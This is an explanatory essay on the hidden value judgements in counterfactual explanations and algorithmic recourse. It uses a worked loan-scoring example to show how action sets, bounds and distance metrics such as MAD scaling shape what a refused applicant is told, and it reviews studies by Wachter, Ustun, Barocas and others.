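# Hidden value judgements in counterfactual explanations and algorithmic recourse

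## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what must be chosen to produce one?

A counterfactual explanation states that a model would have given a different output if certain inputs had been different. It usually concerns a decision about a person. A bank, an employer or a public agency (the decision-maker) enters facts about somebody (the decision subject) into a statistical model, which outputs a score or a yes or no. Each fact, such as income or years in the current job, is a feature. The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), in which a bank refuses a loan to a person who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000.

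Wachter and colleagues were writing about explanations under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law. Such explanations are difficult in practice because models that learn from data are hard to describe. Even a small neural network that they trained on three facts about law students had 941 adjustable weights, and a list of those weights would not help an applicant much. A counterfactual explanation instead reports how the output depends on facts about the person, without describing the weights. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call it now the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand a decision and influence later ones.

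The 2017 proposal gave counterfactual explanations three aims: to help the decision subject understand why the decision was made, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change to get a different result next time, assuming the model stays the same. The third aim has since grown into its own field, algorithmic recourse, where recourse means a person's ability to get a better decision from a model by changing things within their power. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates the question of which profile would have got the loan from the question of which actions would have led to that profile. It reviews more than fifty technical papers, the great majority of which address only the first question.

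### The search for the nearest input

Under the formal definition, a counterfactual explanation gives the values of certain features and the score the model returned, then gives other values for those features that would have produced a different score if "all other variables had remained constant". The loan example hides this last condition. Many such statements are possible for any one decision, so Wachter and colleagues add that an ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible. Borrowing a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactuals, they describe it as the "closest possible world" in which the outcome is different. They note that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure closeness between possible worlds.

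For a computer the idea becomes a minimisation problem. The program looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible, while it raises λ step by step:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the list of the person's actual features, and x′ ("x prime") is a made-up list that the program can alter. The trained model is f, with its weights frozen, and f(x′) is its output for the made-up person. The target y′ is the output that somebody wants instead. The squared gap between f(x′) and y′ is zero when the two match and grows quickly as they move apart. The distance function d measures how far the made-up features are from the real ones. λ (lambda) sets how much the squared gap counts relative to that distance. The program solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. This resembles training a model, except that the program adjusts one row of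 data instead of the weights.

### One applicant, four true statements

An imaginary lender scores loan applicants with points. An applicant gets one point for every $10,000 of income and one for every year in their current job, and loses one for every $10,000 of debt and two for living in a postcode where many past borrowers defaulted. The lender approves applicants who score five or more. One applicant earns $50,000, has spent two years in their job, owes $20,000 and lives in such a postcode. Their score is 5 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 3, so the lender refuses the loan.

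Suppose first that the program may change only income, and that distance is the size of the raise in units of $10,000. With λ at 1, the sum is smallest at a raise of $15,000, which brings the score to 4.5, and the loan is still refused. With λ at 10, the best raise is $19,500. As λ rises further, the best raise approaches $20,000, the smallest raise that gets the loan.

Now free the other three features. Four single changes each bring the applicant to exactly 5:

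| Single change | New score |
|---|---|
| Income rises by $20,000 | 7 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 5 |
| Two more years in the job | 5 + 4 − 2 − 2 = 5 |
| The applicant repays all debt | 5 + 2 − 0 − 2 = 5 |
| A postcode without the penalty | 5 + 2 − 2 − 0 = 5 |

Any combination of a raise and a repayment that adds up to $20,000 also works, which gives 21 statements from two features if the amounts vary in steps of $1,000. Even a pay cut of $10,000 gives a result of 5 if it comes with three more years in the job.

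Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event. The name fits a little loosely, because the film's witnesses contradict each other, while the four statements are all true of the model at once. An auditor who tested each statement against the scoring rule would pass all four, so accuracy cannot determine which one the applicant reads.

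A counterfactual can be true for one applicant but not for others. Raising this applicant's income to $70,000 gets the loan if the rest of the file stays the same, but someone with the same income and postcode, a brand-new job and $40,000 of debt would score 1. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) therefore distinguish a change that works in one person's file from a change that works in every file containing the new value. They prove that no method can always return an explanation, build it entirely from new values, and guarantee that it works in every file containing those values. They also sort counterfactuals into five types and find that nearly all existing methods produce only one of them. Choosing a method therefore limits the type of explanation before anyone decides which feature it should mention.

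### What somebody has to choose

In the minimisation problem the lender's model supplies f and the applicant's file supplies x. The rest comes from whoever builds the explanation tool.

Someone must first decide which features the program may alter. This fixes the action set, which is the set of changes the tool can recommend to a person. If the set includes postcode, a loan applicant may learn that their address alone made the difference. A designer might leave postcode out for the seemingly sensible reason that few people move house to get a loan, but then the applicant may never find out that the lender uses it.

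The distance function ranks the changes that remain. The postcode change is the nearest of the four in the scoring rule's own units, because moving from inside to outside is a change of one, while each of the others is a change of two. If the postcode change is ruled out and a year in the job counts for as much as $5,000, waiting two years is nearest. If a year counts for as much as $30,000, a raise or a repayment is nearest. Some methods replace distance with a cost function, a formula meant to measure how hard a change is for the person. Karimi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example: saving $500 takes more effort than spending it, though the distance is the same in both directions.

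The target outcome must be chosen even when the applicant wants a loan. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a lender also sets an interest rate. Changes that would get the applicant an expensive loan may not get a cheap one. Suppose that a score of 6 earns the lower rate. The applicant then needs $30,000 more income or three more years in the job. Neither clearing the debt nor moving house is enough alone, so two of the four statements no longer hold. The target also doesn't have to be an outcome that anybody wants. In their demonstration on law students, Wachter and colleagues set it at the average predicted grade. For one student with an above-average prediction, the explanation was that an entrance-test score of 34 instead of 39 would have lowered the prediction to average.

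Some explanations also start by comparing the applicant with other people, such as the principal reasons that a US lender must give when it refuses credit. These need a baseline, the person or average against which the applicant falls short. The applicant's income stands out if the baseline is a group with high salaries, but their two years in the job stand out if it is a group with long careers.

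The clause about all other variables remaining constant also requires a choice, because changing one feature can change others. Suppose the applicant gets the extra $20,000 by moving to a new employer. Their years in the job fall to zero, and the score is 7 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 3, the same as it was originally. A designer can ignore such effects, as Wachter and colleagues knowingly did, or add a causal model, a set of equations that specify which features change when an action changes another.

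The last choice is how many statements to give. Wachter and colleagues often prefer several, because a single one may concern a feature that the person cannot change, even when they could change others. But several statements can reveal a lender's model. An applicant who knows that the points add up, and who receives all four statements, can work out that $20,000 of income, two years in the job, $20,000 of debt and the postcode carry the same weight, and can then predict the decision on any other file. A lender that regards its model as a trade secret therefore has reason to give only one or two.

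### When a choice is normative

Not all of the choices in building a tool involve ethics. Some are technical, meaning that the facts and the stated goal settle them. The choice of minimisation algorithm is an example, since Wachter and colleagues report that any optimiser able to train the model seemed to work equally well. Others are arbitrary, because no reason favours one option over another. A choice is normative when it rests on a normative assumption, a premise about what is good, fair, reasonable or someone's responsibility.

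As a rough test, a choice is normative rather than technical if two engineers who agree on every fact about the model, the data and the applicant would still have reason to make it differently because they disagree about what people can fairly ask of one another. That disagreement gives them no reason to choose different optimisers, but they may well differ over how many dollars a year of waiting is worth, or whether to tell the applicant about the postcode.

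The test concerns the reasons that bear on a choice, regardless of what the designer intended. Wachter and colleagues start their program from random points, so it can produce different answers. A lender that sends out whichever answer comes up first has made no judgement about burdens, yet one applicant starts a two-year wait while another tries to find $20,000. The choice between those answers is arbitrary, but the two engineers could still argue about the policy of leaving it to chance, and probably should.

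Wachter and colleagues, who proposed the method, call their distance function only a sensible first choice. They say a better one may depend on the person's capabilities, the mutability of the features and ethical or legal requirements, among other things, and they leave the matter to future work. Karimi and colleagues, after reviewing the candidates, write that definitions of distance and cost "cannot arise from a technical perspective alone". Researchers agree that some judgement is involved, but dispute how much depends on it and who is in a position to exercise it.

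This choice matters a great deal when the three aims conflict. Huang and Grote observe that the features that give a person grounds to contest a decision, such as race, gender or age, tend to be hard to change, while recourse needs features that people can change. A single counterfactual will therefore seldom serve both purposes. The postcode statement is useful to an applicant who suspects unfair treatment but nearly useless as advice, and the reverse is true of the income statement. A lender that would rather not discuss postcodes can send the income statement without saying anything false. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) call this kind of selection "explanation hacking" in their paper *Explanation Hacking*, and they regard explanations designed for recourse as especially open to it.

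Barocas and colleagues group counterfactual explanations and principal reasons together as "feature-highlighting explanations", since both show the person a few features and withhold the rest. They argue that producing one takes "many consequential and subjective choices" that the producers rarely discuss, and that these explanations are useful only under four assumptions: that a change in a feature corresponds to an action in the world; that different features can be put on one scale using only the spread of the training data; that an explanation can disregard decisions in other areas of the person's life; and that the model is stable over time, has an output that moves in only one direction as a feature rises, and has only two possible outcomes. They also identify three tensions. To respect a person's autonomy, the decision-maker has to judge what is good for that person, and has to pry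 to judge well. Partial disclosure gives the decision-maker a new power, which it may use for its own ends. And the obvious remedies, giving people more explanations or letting them experiment with the model, risk exposing a model that the firm wants to keep secret.

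## Who decides which features a person can change?

The four statements about the loan applicant came from a program that could alter any feature. Advice needs tighter limits, since a refused applicant gains little from hearing that the bank would have lent to someone ten years younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, wrote down the version of the problem that later work on recourse has largely adopted. Their program may alter only inputs that count as "actionable", and it solves this:

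minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a lists how much each feature in the person's file x changes, so x + a is the file after the changes. The model f returns +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. An action must belong to the action set A(x) and lead to approval, f(x + a) = +1. The cost function ranks only the actions that meet both conditions.

The designer specifies the action set, which lists the permitted changes to each feature. A feature is immutable if nobody is allowed to change it. Age, for example, can be treated as immutable. A feature is conditionally immutable if only some people are allowed to change it. A doctorate fits this category because a person can earn one but cannot then undo it. The designer can also add rules that connect features, such as allowing at most one feature in a group to change.

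The models in the paper are linear, which means that they add up weighted features, much like the imaginary lender's points. For such models, a standard solver can search the whole action set, which took less than a tenth of a second per person in the paper's experiments. The solver returns either the easiest action that works or a proof that none does. Ustun and colleagues treat that proof as a certificate that the model gives this person no recourse. Wachter and colleagues' method cannot produce such a certificate, because its search may miss an action that works. But the proof covers only the actions in A(x), so "no recourse" means that nothing on the designer's list works, and a reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell how long that list was.

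### Reasons to leave a feature out

Ustun and colleagues warn that a model may fail to provide recourse if it uses features that are immutable, are conditionally immutable, or "should not be considered actionable". Their example of the last kind is being married. People can marry and divorce, so presumably they exclude this feature because they think a bank should not recommend that someone marry. Most readers will agree, but this is a judgement about what a bank may ask of people, and they list it alongside facts about ageing.

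A designer can have at least three reasons to exclude a feature. The person may be unable to change it. The change may be possible but wrong to ask for. Or the decision-maker may not want people to make the change, usually because it would win approval without making them better borrowers. In the German credit data that Ustun and colleagues use, having a telephone raises an applicant's score, and their program suggests getting one to both of the refused applicants they present. A lender might well exclude that option as gaming. In content moderation, preventing gaming can be the whole purpose of the analysis. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) describes audits in which the action set lists what a malicious user might try, and a model is vulnerable if any of those actions works.

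The decision-maker's wishes do not always deserve respect, though. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, give the example of an African-American job-seeker who changes their name so that employers will take their CV seriously. The change is possible, and it works against a biased model. They think it may also be justified, because the name should never have affected the decision. If a designer bars name changes as manipulation, the job-seeker has no way around the bias.

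In all three cases, the formula sets the permitted change to zero. A verdict of "no recourse" can therefore mean that the applicant cannot change the outcome, that the designer is avoiding an offensive suggestion, or that the lender is protecting itself.

Published action sets differ on which features a person can change. Ustun and colleagues treat a history of overdue payments as fixed in one credit dataset, but in two others they let people change the number of late payments or whether they have missed any. Both choices are defensible, because nobody can undo a late payment but a lender may count only recent ones. In the German data, a person can stop being unemployed but cannot move into a skilled job or switch between renting and owning a home. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, use housing as an example of a feature that can switch between owning, renting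 and other arrangements. Kothari and colleagues use getting married as an example of a change that must also set "single" to false. These last two examples only illustrate how to write constraints, and neither paper recommends that lenders adopt them. Berk Ustun is an author of all three papers, so the differences do not come from rival schools of thought.

### How far a feature can move

Once the designer has decided which features may change, each one still needs a bound, the furthest value a person can reach. Ustun and colleagues prove that these bounds can determine whether a person has recourse. If no feature has a bound, a linear model gives everyone recourse as long as one actionable feature has a nonzero weight, because a large enough change in that feature can outweigh all the others. If every feature has a bound, a model with even one immutable feature may leave some people without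 recourse. Many bounds follow from the feature's definition, as with a count of months out of the last six, but income has no such natural limit.

The imaginary applicant has three points and needs five. Suppose the designer rules out moving house, and also rules out waiting, because the applicant wants the loan now. The designer decides that income can rise by at most $10,000 and debt can fall by at most $5,000. The highest score the applicant can reach is then 6 + 2 − 1.5 − 2 = 4.5, so the verdict is "no recourse". If debt can fall by $10,000 instead, the highest score is 5 and the applicant has recourse, although neither the lender's model nor the applicant has changed. The verdict depends on someone's estimate of how much debt a person earning $50,000 can pay off, and how soon.

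Ustun and colleagues recommend loose bounds to keep an audit from finding that people have no recourse when they do. They accept that a model can then provide recourse "superficially" by requiring drastic changes, and they expect an auditor to notice how difficult those changes would be. Under the imaginary scoring rule, an applicant with the same income and postcode, a brand-new job and $400,000 of debt scores −37. Without a bound on income, that person has recourse too, through a $420,000 raise. An audit with loose bounds could therefore clear a model that hardly any refused applicant could satisfy. Two engineers with the same data could reasonably disagree about whether that is worse than wrongly telling people they have no recourse.

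The same difficulty affects a newer measure. Cheon and colleagues give each feature a responsiveness score, the share of permitted changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. If the imaginary applicant's income can rise in steps of $10,000 up to $40,000, three of the four possible raises succeed, so income scores 0.75. With a limit of $100,000 it scores 0.9, and with a limit of $10,000 it scores zero. Cheon and colleagues say that a score based on indisputable limits is an upper bound on the true score. This is right for a score of zero but not in general, as their own example shows. A person with three loans would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores two thirds. If the person can afford to pay off only one loan, the true score is 1.

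It is harder to decide whether moving out of the penalised postcode is actionable than to set bounds in dollars. The answer also determines the verdict, because moving would be enough on its own to get the applicant approved. A designer who treats the move as actionable assumes that a lender may fairly suggest leaving a home, and perhaps relatives and a school, to get a loan. The designer also assumes that the applicant could find and afford somewhere else to live. A designer who rules the move out assumes that the applicant would not or should not move, which is wrong for someone who was about to move anyway.

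Whether an action set should include changing postcode may depend on what the set is for. In a letter to the applicant, leaving out the postcode avoids a demeaning suggestion but also hides the model's penalty for living there. In an audit, leaving it out makes the penalty visible, because people who could qualify only by moving are counted as having no recourse. An auditor who allowed moves would report fewer people without recourse. A single action set used for both purposes is likely to serve one of them badly.

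### Three credit-scoring experiments

Ustun and colleagues tested their method on three public credit datasets. They measured difficulty by the largest shift, in population percentiles, that a person must make in any one feature. A difficulty of 0.20 means that the person must move some feature by at least 20 percentiles.

The first dataset covers 30,000 people and is used to predict who will default on a credit card payment. The researchers trained a series of models that differed only in how strongly the training procedure penalised large weights, which tends to remove features from the model. The action set let people change their spending, payments and education, though education could only rise. The strength of the penalty made little difference to accuracy. Everyone had recourse under weak penalties, but stronger ones left some people with none and raised the median cost for those who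 still had it from 0.20 to 0.39. By changing the action set, the researchers traced the lack of recourse to one immutable feature, whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan. A lender could replace it with a feature for recent defaults, which can change over time.

The second experiment used data on 150,000 people and treated every feature as actionable except age and number of dependents. One model was trained on 112,500 of these people. A second was trained on the same group without the 14,380 people under 35, as happens when lenders have few records of young borrowers. Both models approved 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The action set was the same for both, so the difference came from the training data.

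In the third experiment, researchers trained a model on data from 1,000 German applicants that excluded gender, then compared men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk. The cost of recourse could still differ between them.

These experiments make a fair case for the method. A lender that looked only at accuracy would have missed all three effects, and a written action set lets an outsider rerun the audit with different assumptions. But the results also depend on those assumptions. For one 28-year-old in the second experiment, the recommended changes include increasing the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. Nobody would give that advice on purpose, but it was generated because the model happened to give such payments a positive weight and the action set allowed the count to rise.

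### One action set for everybody

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, a computer scientist and a philosopher, argue that people need recourse in order to plan their lives, but they object to who defines it. Ustun and colleagues give current debt as an example of something a person can change. But an American with a very large, high-interest student loan may never manage to pay it down, and US law rarely lets bankruptcy cancel student debt. Ustun and colleagues also give the example of opening a savings or retirement account, but an undocumented immigrant may be unable to open either. Because people differ in which features they can change, a single list for the whole population will be wrong about somebody. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano conclude that designers should not decide on their own which features count as changeable, and propose panels of affected people and experts.

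The list of changeable features can also miss that some changes can't be combined. Somebody might be able to take a master's degree, or to work overtime and pay off debt, but not both at once. If every recommendation requires both, the person can't follow any of them, even though each change is possible on its own. Advice from separate decisions can also conflict. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe an academic whom research universities advise to publish more and teaching colleges advise to build a longer teaching record. Following either recommendation rules out the other.

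Ustun and colleagues prove that a linear model gives everybody recourse if all its features are actionable and it approves some people and refuses others. The proof relies on the refused person changing their file to match any approved one. That works only if the person can change every feature at once, by whatever amount is needed. Their software can forbid particular combinations of changes, so this objection does not defeat the method, but somebody has to know which combinations to forbid.

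Some actions also depend on other people, and the formula does not specify whose actions count. The German action set lets applicants acquire a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not. This depends less on the applicant than on whether a solvent friend or relative will agree. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano raise the related case of a hospital patient too ill to challenge an insurer, and argue that relatives should be able to act for the patient.

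An obvious response is to ask each person what they can change. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, studied how this would affect recourse. They distinguish hard constraints, which name the features a person cannot change, from soft constraints, which rank or score the remaining features by difficulty. Their main test used artificial loan applications generated from equations that imitate the German data. Income, savings, loan length and loan size could in principle be changed, and the researchers let each simulated person change all four or a random three, two or one of them.

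The first of the two methods compared was an exhaustive search that used the equations and could recommend only changes that left the person with a profile at least as typical of the data as before. The second, a trained neural network, was much faster, but its training only discouraged atypical profiles without ruling them out.

| Features each person can change | Exhaustive search: recourse found | Network: decision reversed | Network: typical profile |
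|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When people could change only two features, the search found recourse for little more than half of them. The network still reversed nearly every decision, but more than half of its recommendations led to profiles less typical than the original ones. On real credit data, where only the network could run, the share of reversed decisions fell from 88% to about 75% when the researchers let each person change only a random selection of features.

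Rankings gave weaker protection than hard constraints. When simulated people ranked all four features but excluded none, the search found recourse as often as before. But between 39% and 49% of them received advice to change a feature they had ranked among the hardest, compared with 61% when the search did not use the rankings. Someone who cannot change a feature may well receive advice to change it if they can only say that changing it would be difficult.

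Budde and colleagues also randomly assigned race labels to the simulated applicants, so race affected neither their finances nor the model. They then made action sets depend on race. Most applicants labelled "white" tended to be able to change their income and savings, while most of the others could more often change the size and length of the loan. The groups differed in both the cost of recourse and the plausibility of the results. An audit with one action set for everybody would have missed these differences, because nothing else in the data depended on race.

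All these tests used simulated preferences, so the figures do not show how many real applicants lack recourse. But they suggest that much of the recourse that earlier methods found depends on assuming that everyone can change every feature on the common list.

### What people make of actionable advice

Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 participants to imagine that AI systems at five banks had refused them a home loan. One bank gave no reason. Two gave a reason; one cited insufficient income and the other cited an insufficient bank balance. The last two gave advice; one suggested raising monthly income by 10% and the other suggested asking for 10% less money.

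Participants preferred advice to an explanation that gave only a cause. On five-point scales, they rated advice 0.63 points higher for actionability, 0.38 higher for the attractiveness of the bank and 0.32 higher for fairness. They rated asking for a smaller loan 0.39 points more actionable than earning more, but found the bank that suggested it 0.20 points less attractive. The difference in fairness between these two pieces of advice was not statistically significant. Langer and Valera had expected the easier advice to score higher on all three measures, and in hindsight they suggest that people had imagined wanting that amount of money for a reason.

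That result bears on action sets that treat the size of the loan as just another feature. One recommendation in the German experiment of Ustun and colleagues is for an applicant who wanted $7,432 over 36 months to request $912 over seven months and get a telephone. This advice is actionable only in the sense that the applicant can agree to borrow about an eighth of what they wanted.

The participants in the bank study had no real loan at stake, and a 10% rise in income may be a much bigger change than a 10% cut in the loan. Langer and Valera themselves call actionability subjective, because one person may be unable to do what another can, and the same person's answer may change over time. They also mention earlier research in which people playing loan officers thought it impolite to tell applicants to earn more by changing jobs. That objection is to making the suggestion, so it would hold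 even for applicants who could easily find a better-paid job.

People's sense of what they can act on may be mistaken, too. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared how actionable people found an explanation with how well they did on tests of changing the outcome. Explanations that listed each feature's contribution made people feel able to act, but barely improved their test results compared with no explanation. Counterfactual explanations did improve the results, but they may also have made people worse at predicting the model's other decisions, possibly by drawing attention to the few features that could change.

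In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos found that reason codes, which name the features that counted against a person, served people better than a single counterfactual when circumstances unknown to the system mattered a lot. This is probably because people with reason codes could apply their own knowledge of what they were able to change, whereas with a counterfactual the choice of what to change had already been made for them.

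### Constraints that nobody disputes

A defender of recourse can reply that many constraints are facts. Nobody gets younger, a count of bank accounts is a whole number, and a person cannot be single and married at once. Getting these right is important technical work. Kothari and colleagues developed recourse verification, a procedure that lists every set of feature values a person could reach under given constraints and checks the model's decision for each one. If the list is complete and every decision is a refusal, the person has no recourse. Their audits used only constraints they call "indisputable", which apply to everybody and can mostly be read off the definitions of the features. The table gives the share of refused applicants who had no recourse even with only these constraints, under three common types of model.

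| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (5,842 people) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| GiveMeSomeCredit (120,268 people) | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the home equity data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could have left fewer people without recourse by choosing XGBoost, with almost no loss of accuracy. Mishandling the facts about which changes are possible also had large effects. When the auditors enforced only simple constraints, such as whole numbers and features that can only rise, the 2019 method of Ustun and colleagues appeared to find recourse for about 99% of people refused under logistic regression. Another popular tool, DiCE, recommended impossible changes to 42.1% of those refused under XGBoost.

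Part of the action set is factual, though a smaller part than the word "indisputable" suggests. Kothari and colleagues list constraints that include a ban on changing protected attributes, and one of their examples is that the number of dependents "should not change". That number can change, because people have children, so the constraint is again a view about what a lender may ask. Age cannot fall, but Ustun and colleagues treat it as unable to change at all, which is true only if nobody may be asked to wait. Kothari and colleagues let it rise, so that two more years of account history make a person two years older. Choosing between these treatments means deciding how long an applicant can reasonably wait.

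The strongest part of the reply is that adding a constraint can only remove actions, so a person who has no recourse under a short list of constraints has none under any longer list that includes it. Kothari and colleagues therefore suggest that people who disagree about what is actionable should run the audit with only the constraints they all accept. If the model still leaves applicants without recourse, nobody in the dispute can blame the result on someone else's assumptions. A person who has recourse under the shared constraints may still lose it when others are added, so they say that such audits should flag harmful models but not certify safe ones. An audit of this kind would find that the imaginary applicant on $50,000 has recourse, because nothing in the definition of income rules out a $20,000 raise.

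## What makes one counterfactual closer than another?

An action set usually allows several changes that would get the applicant approved, and most methods report the nearest one. To rank them, a program needs a scale that sets how many dollars count as much as one year. The imaginary lender's points don't provide this scale, because the raise, the wait, the repayment and the move each add two points. The designer has to get it from somewhere else, and most designers take it from the data.

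### Putting dollars and years on one scale

The most familiar formula is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry. The program squares the change in each feature k, adds up the squares and takes the root:

d(x, x′) = √( Σ (x′ₖ − xₖ)² )

On raw numbers this gives nonsense. A $20,000 raise lies 20,000 away and a two-year wait lies 2 away, yet the two would tie if the lender recorded income in units of $10,000. Designers therefore divide each change by a number that reflects how much the feature varies between people. Wachter and colleagues settled on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of a feature's values from their own median. They also added up the sizes of the changes instead of their squares, which gives what mathematicians call an L1 distance:

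d(x, x′) = Σ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose five applicants earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $200,000. The median is $50,000, and the distances from it are $20,000, $10,000, zero, $10,000 and $150,000, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is $10,000. The standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, is about $63,000 because the one high earner raises it. A $20,000 raise is therefore two MADs but only about a third of a standard deviation.

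Where the files come from also matters. Suppose the lender could have gathered its data either in a factory town, where wages are similar but some people have been in their jobs for decades, or in a city, where salaries vary widely and nearly everybody changed jobs recently. In the town, the MADs are $10,000 for income, 4 years for time in the job and $8,000 for debt. In the city, they are $25,000, 1 year and $16,000. The scoring rule and the applicant are the same in both cases.

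| Single change | Distance with factory-town data | Distance with city data |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises by $20,000 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Two more years in the job | 0.5 | 2 |
| The applicant repays all $20,000 of debt | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The applicant gets the advice to wait two years with the town's data and to earn more with the city's. Dividing the MAD of income by the MAD of years shows that one year counts as much as $2,500 in the town and $25,000 in the city, and neither figure reflects this applicant's own circumstances.

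Euclidean distance, which squares the changes, gives a third answer. With the town's MADs as the scale, the nearest approved file has about $1,134 more income, 1.8 more years in the job and $726 less debt. It lies 0.48 away, slightly nearer than the two-year wait at 0.5. Under the L1 formula the same changes lie 0.66 away, so the wait is nearer. Squaring shrinks small changes relative to large ones, so Euclidean distance favours small changes to several features. For a model that adds up points, the L1 formula instead puts the whole change on whichever feature needs the smallest scaled change per point. Two engineers who agree on every number in the file may still have reason to choose different formulas, if one thinks nobody should be given more than one task and the other would rather spread the burden.

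The postcode has no usable MAD. If most people live outside the penalised area, both the median and the typical distance from it are zero, and the program can't divide by zero, so somebody has to make up a scale. With a scale of 1, moving house is at a distance of 1, farther than the wait in the town or the raise in the city. With a scale of 2, its distance is 0.5, which ties with the wait in the town and makes it the closest option in the city. With a scale of 0.01, its distance is 100 and it never appears, much as if the designer had removed it from the action set.

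Ustun and colleagues use percentiles instead. For each feature j, Qⱼ(v) is the share of the population with a value of v or less. In their credit audits, the cost of an action a was its largest percentile shift, or in symbols:

cost = max |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

Scoring a plan by its largest percentile shift is easy to understand but less useful for ranking plans, because it ignores every other shift. If a $20,000 raise moves an applicant up 25 percentiles in income, a plan that requires only the raise gets the same score as one that also requires moving up 25 percentiles in both savings and education.

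For the lists of options that a refused person would read, Ustun and colleagues add up a different quantity across the features:

cost = Σ log( (1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ)) / (1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ)) )

(The printed version inverts the fraction, which would give a raise a negative cost.) Going from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income costs log(0.50/0.45), or 0.11. Going from the 90th to the 95th costs log(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, because the cost depends on the ratio between the shares of people above the old and new incomes. This fits the idea that progress gets harder near the top. But by default the same percentile change costs the same for every feature, and Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes all features are equally hard to change. They suggest that an expert could supply different weights, which again requires somebody to judge how much a change in one feature is worth in terms of another.

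### Law students with impossible grades

The same effect appeared in a network that Wachter and colleagues trained in 2017 on data about law students. Its inputs were race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance-exam score, and the target was the average prediction, which they set at zero. The table shows two of the students, with race limited to the two values in the data.

| Student's prediction | Actual file | Nearest file, plain Euclidean distance | Nearest file, each change divided by its standard deviation |
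|---|---|---|---|
| −0.19 (below average) | Exam 30.5, GPA 3.3 | Exam 31.2, GPA 4.4 | Exam 33.0, GPA 3.3 |
| 0.26 (above average) | Exam 36, GPA 3.9 | Exam 38.2, GPA 1.2 | Exam 32.3, GPA 3.8 |

GPA varies over a few points and the exam over tens of points. Without rescaling, a full grade point counts for no more than one exam mark, so the program changes grades freely and gives the first student a GPA above the usual American maximum of 4.0. After rescaling, the grades hardly move and the advice is about the exam. Wachter and colleagues fairly describe the first result as an artefact of the distance function. The second result is also better advice, because a graduate can retake an exam but not a degree. This is luck, since the standard deviations used for rescaling contain no information about who has graduated.

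Race also changed when the search had no constraints. The data record it as 0 or 1, but the program returned −0.65 for the first student and 2.02 for the second. The researchers then ran the search with race fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and kept the nearer answer. In the version published in 2018, they repeated this for five other students. With the L1 formula and MADs, the nearest file had the same GPA for all five, but for both Black students it had a higher exam score and a different race.

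### Spread and effort

Barocas and colleagues object to taking the scale from the data at all. In their example, a year on the job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders may then explain similar refusals differently, and nothing outside the data shows which is right. They argue that for someone who has to act on the explanation, the sensible reference point is the money, effort or time the change would take.

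The objection also seems logically right to me, because spread describes how people differ from one another at a given moment, whereas effort concerns how one person changes.

Inherited wealth varies widely, so it has a large median absolute deviation (MAD). A distance formula that divides each change by the feature's MAD would therefore treat gaining a fortune as a small change. Similarly, in a city where surgeons earn far more than nurses, the pay gap makes a $20,000 raise count as a small change for both.

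Wachter and colleagues defend the L1 formula as a sensible model of mistakes in people's files. One use of a counterfactual explanation is to help people find such mistakes, and for that purpose the distance should reflect how likely a mistake is, not how hard a change is. This works reasonably well for someone who wants to contest a decision, but it is little help to someone who wants advice. Even for contesting a decision, the spread of incomes among customers is at best a rough guide to how often a bank records an income wrongly.

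An arithmetical slip in Venkatasubramanian and Alfano shows how much depends on the exchange rate. They imagine a university that admits applicants if

0.5 × SAT/1500 + 0.5 × GPA/3 ≥ 1

where the SAT is an American admissions test. A student with a GPA of 3.0 and an SAT score of 1200 reaches only 0.9. Either an SAT score of 1500 or a GPA of 3.6 would be enough. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano assume that raising a GPA by 0.1 is as hard as gaining 10 SAT points, so they give GPA a weight of 100 and the SAT a weight of 1. The SAT route then costs 300. They put the GPA route at 100 × (3.6 − 3.0) = 600 and conclude that the student should retake the test. But 100 × 0.6 is 60, so on their own assumption the student should work on their grades.

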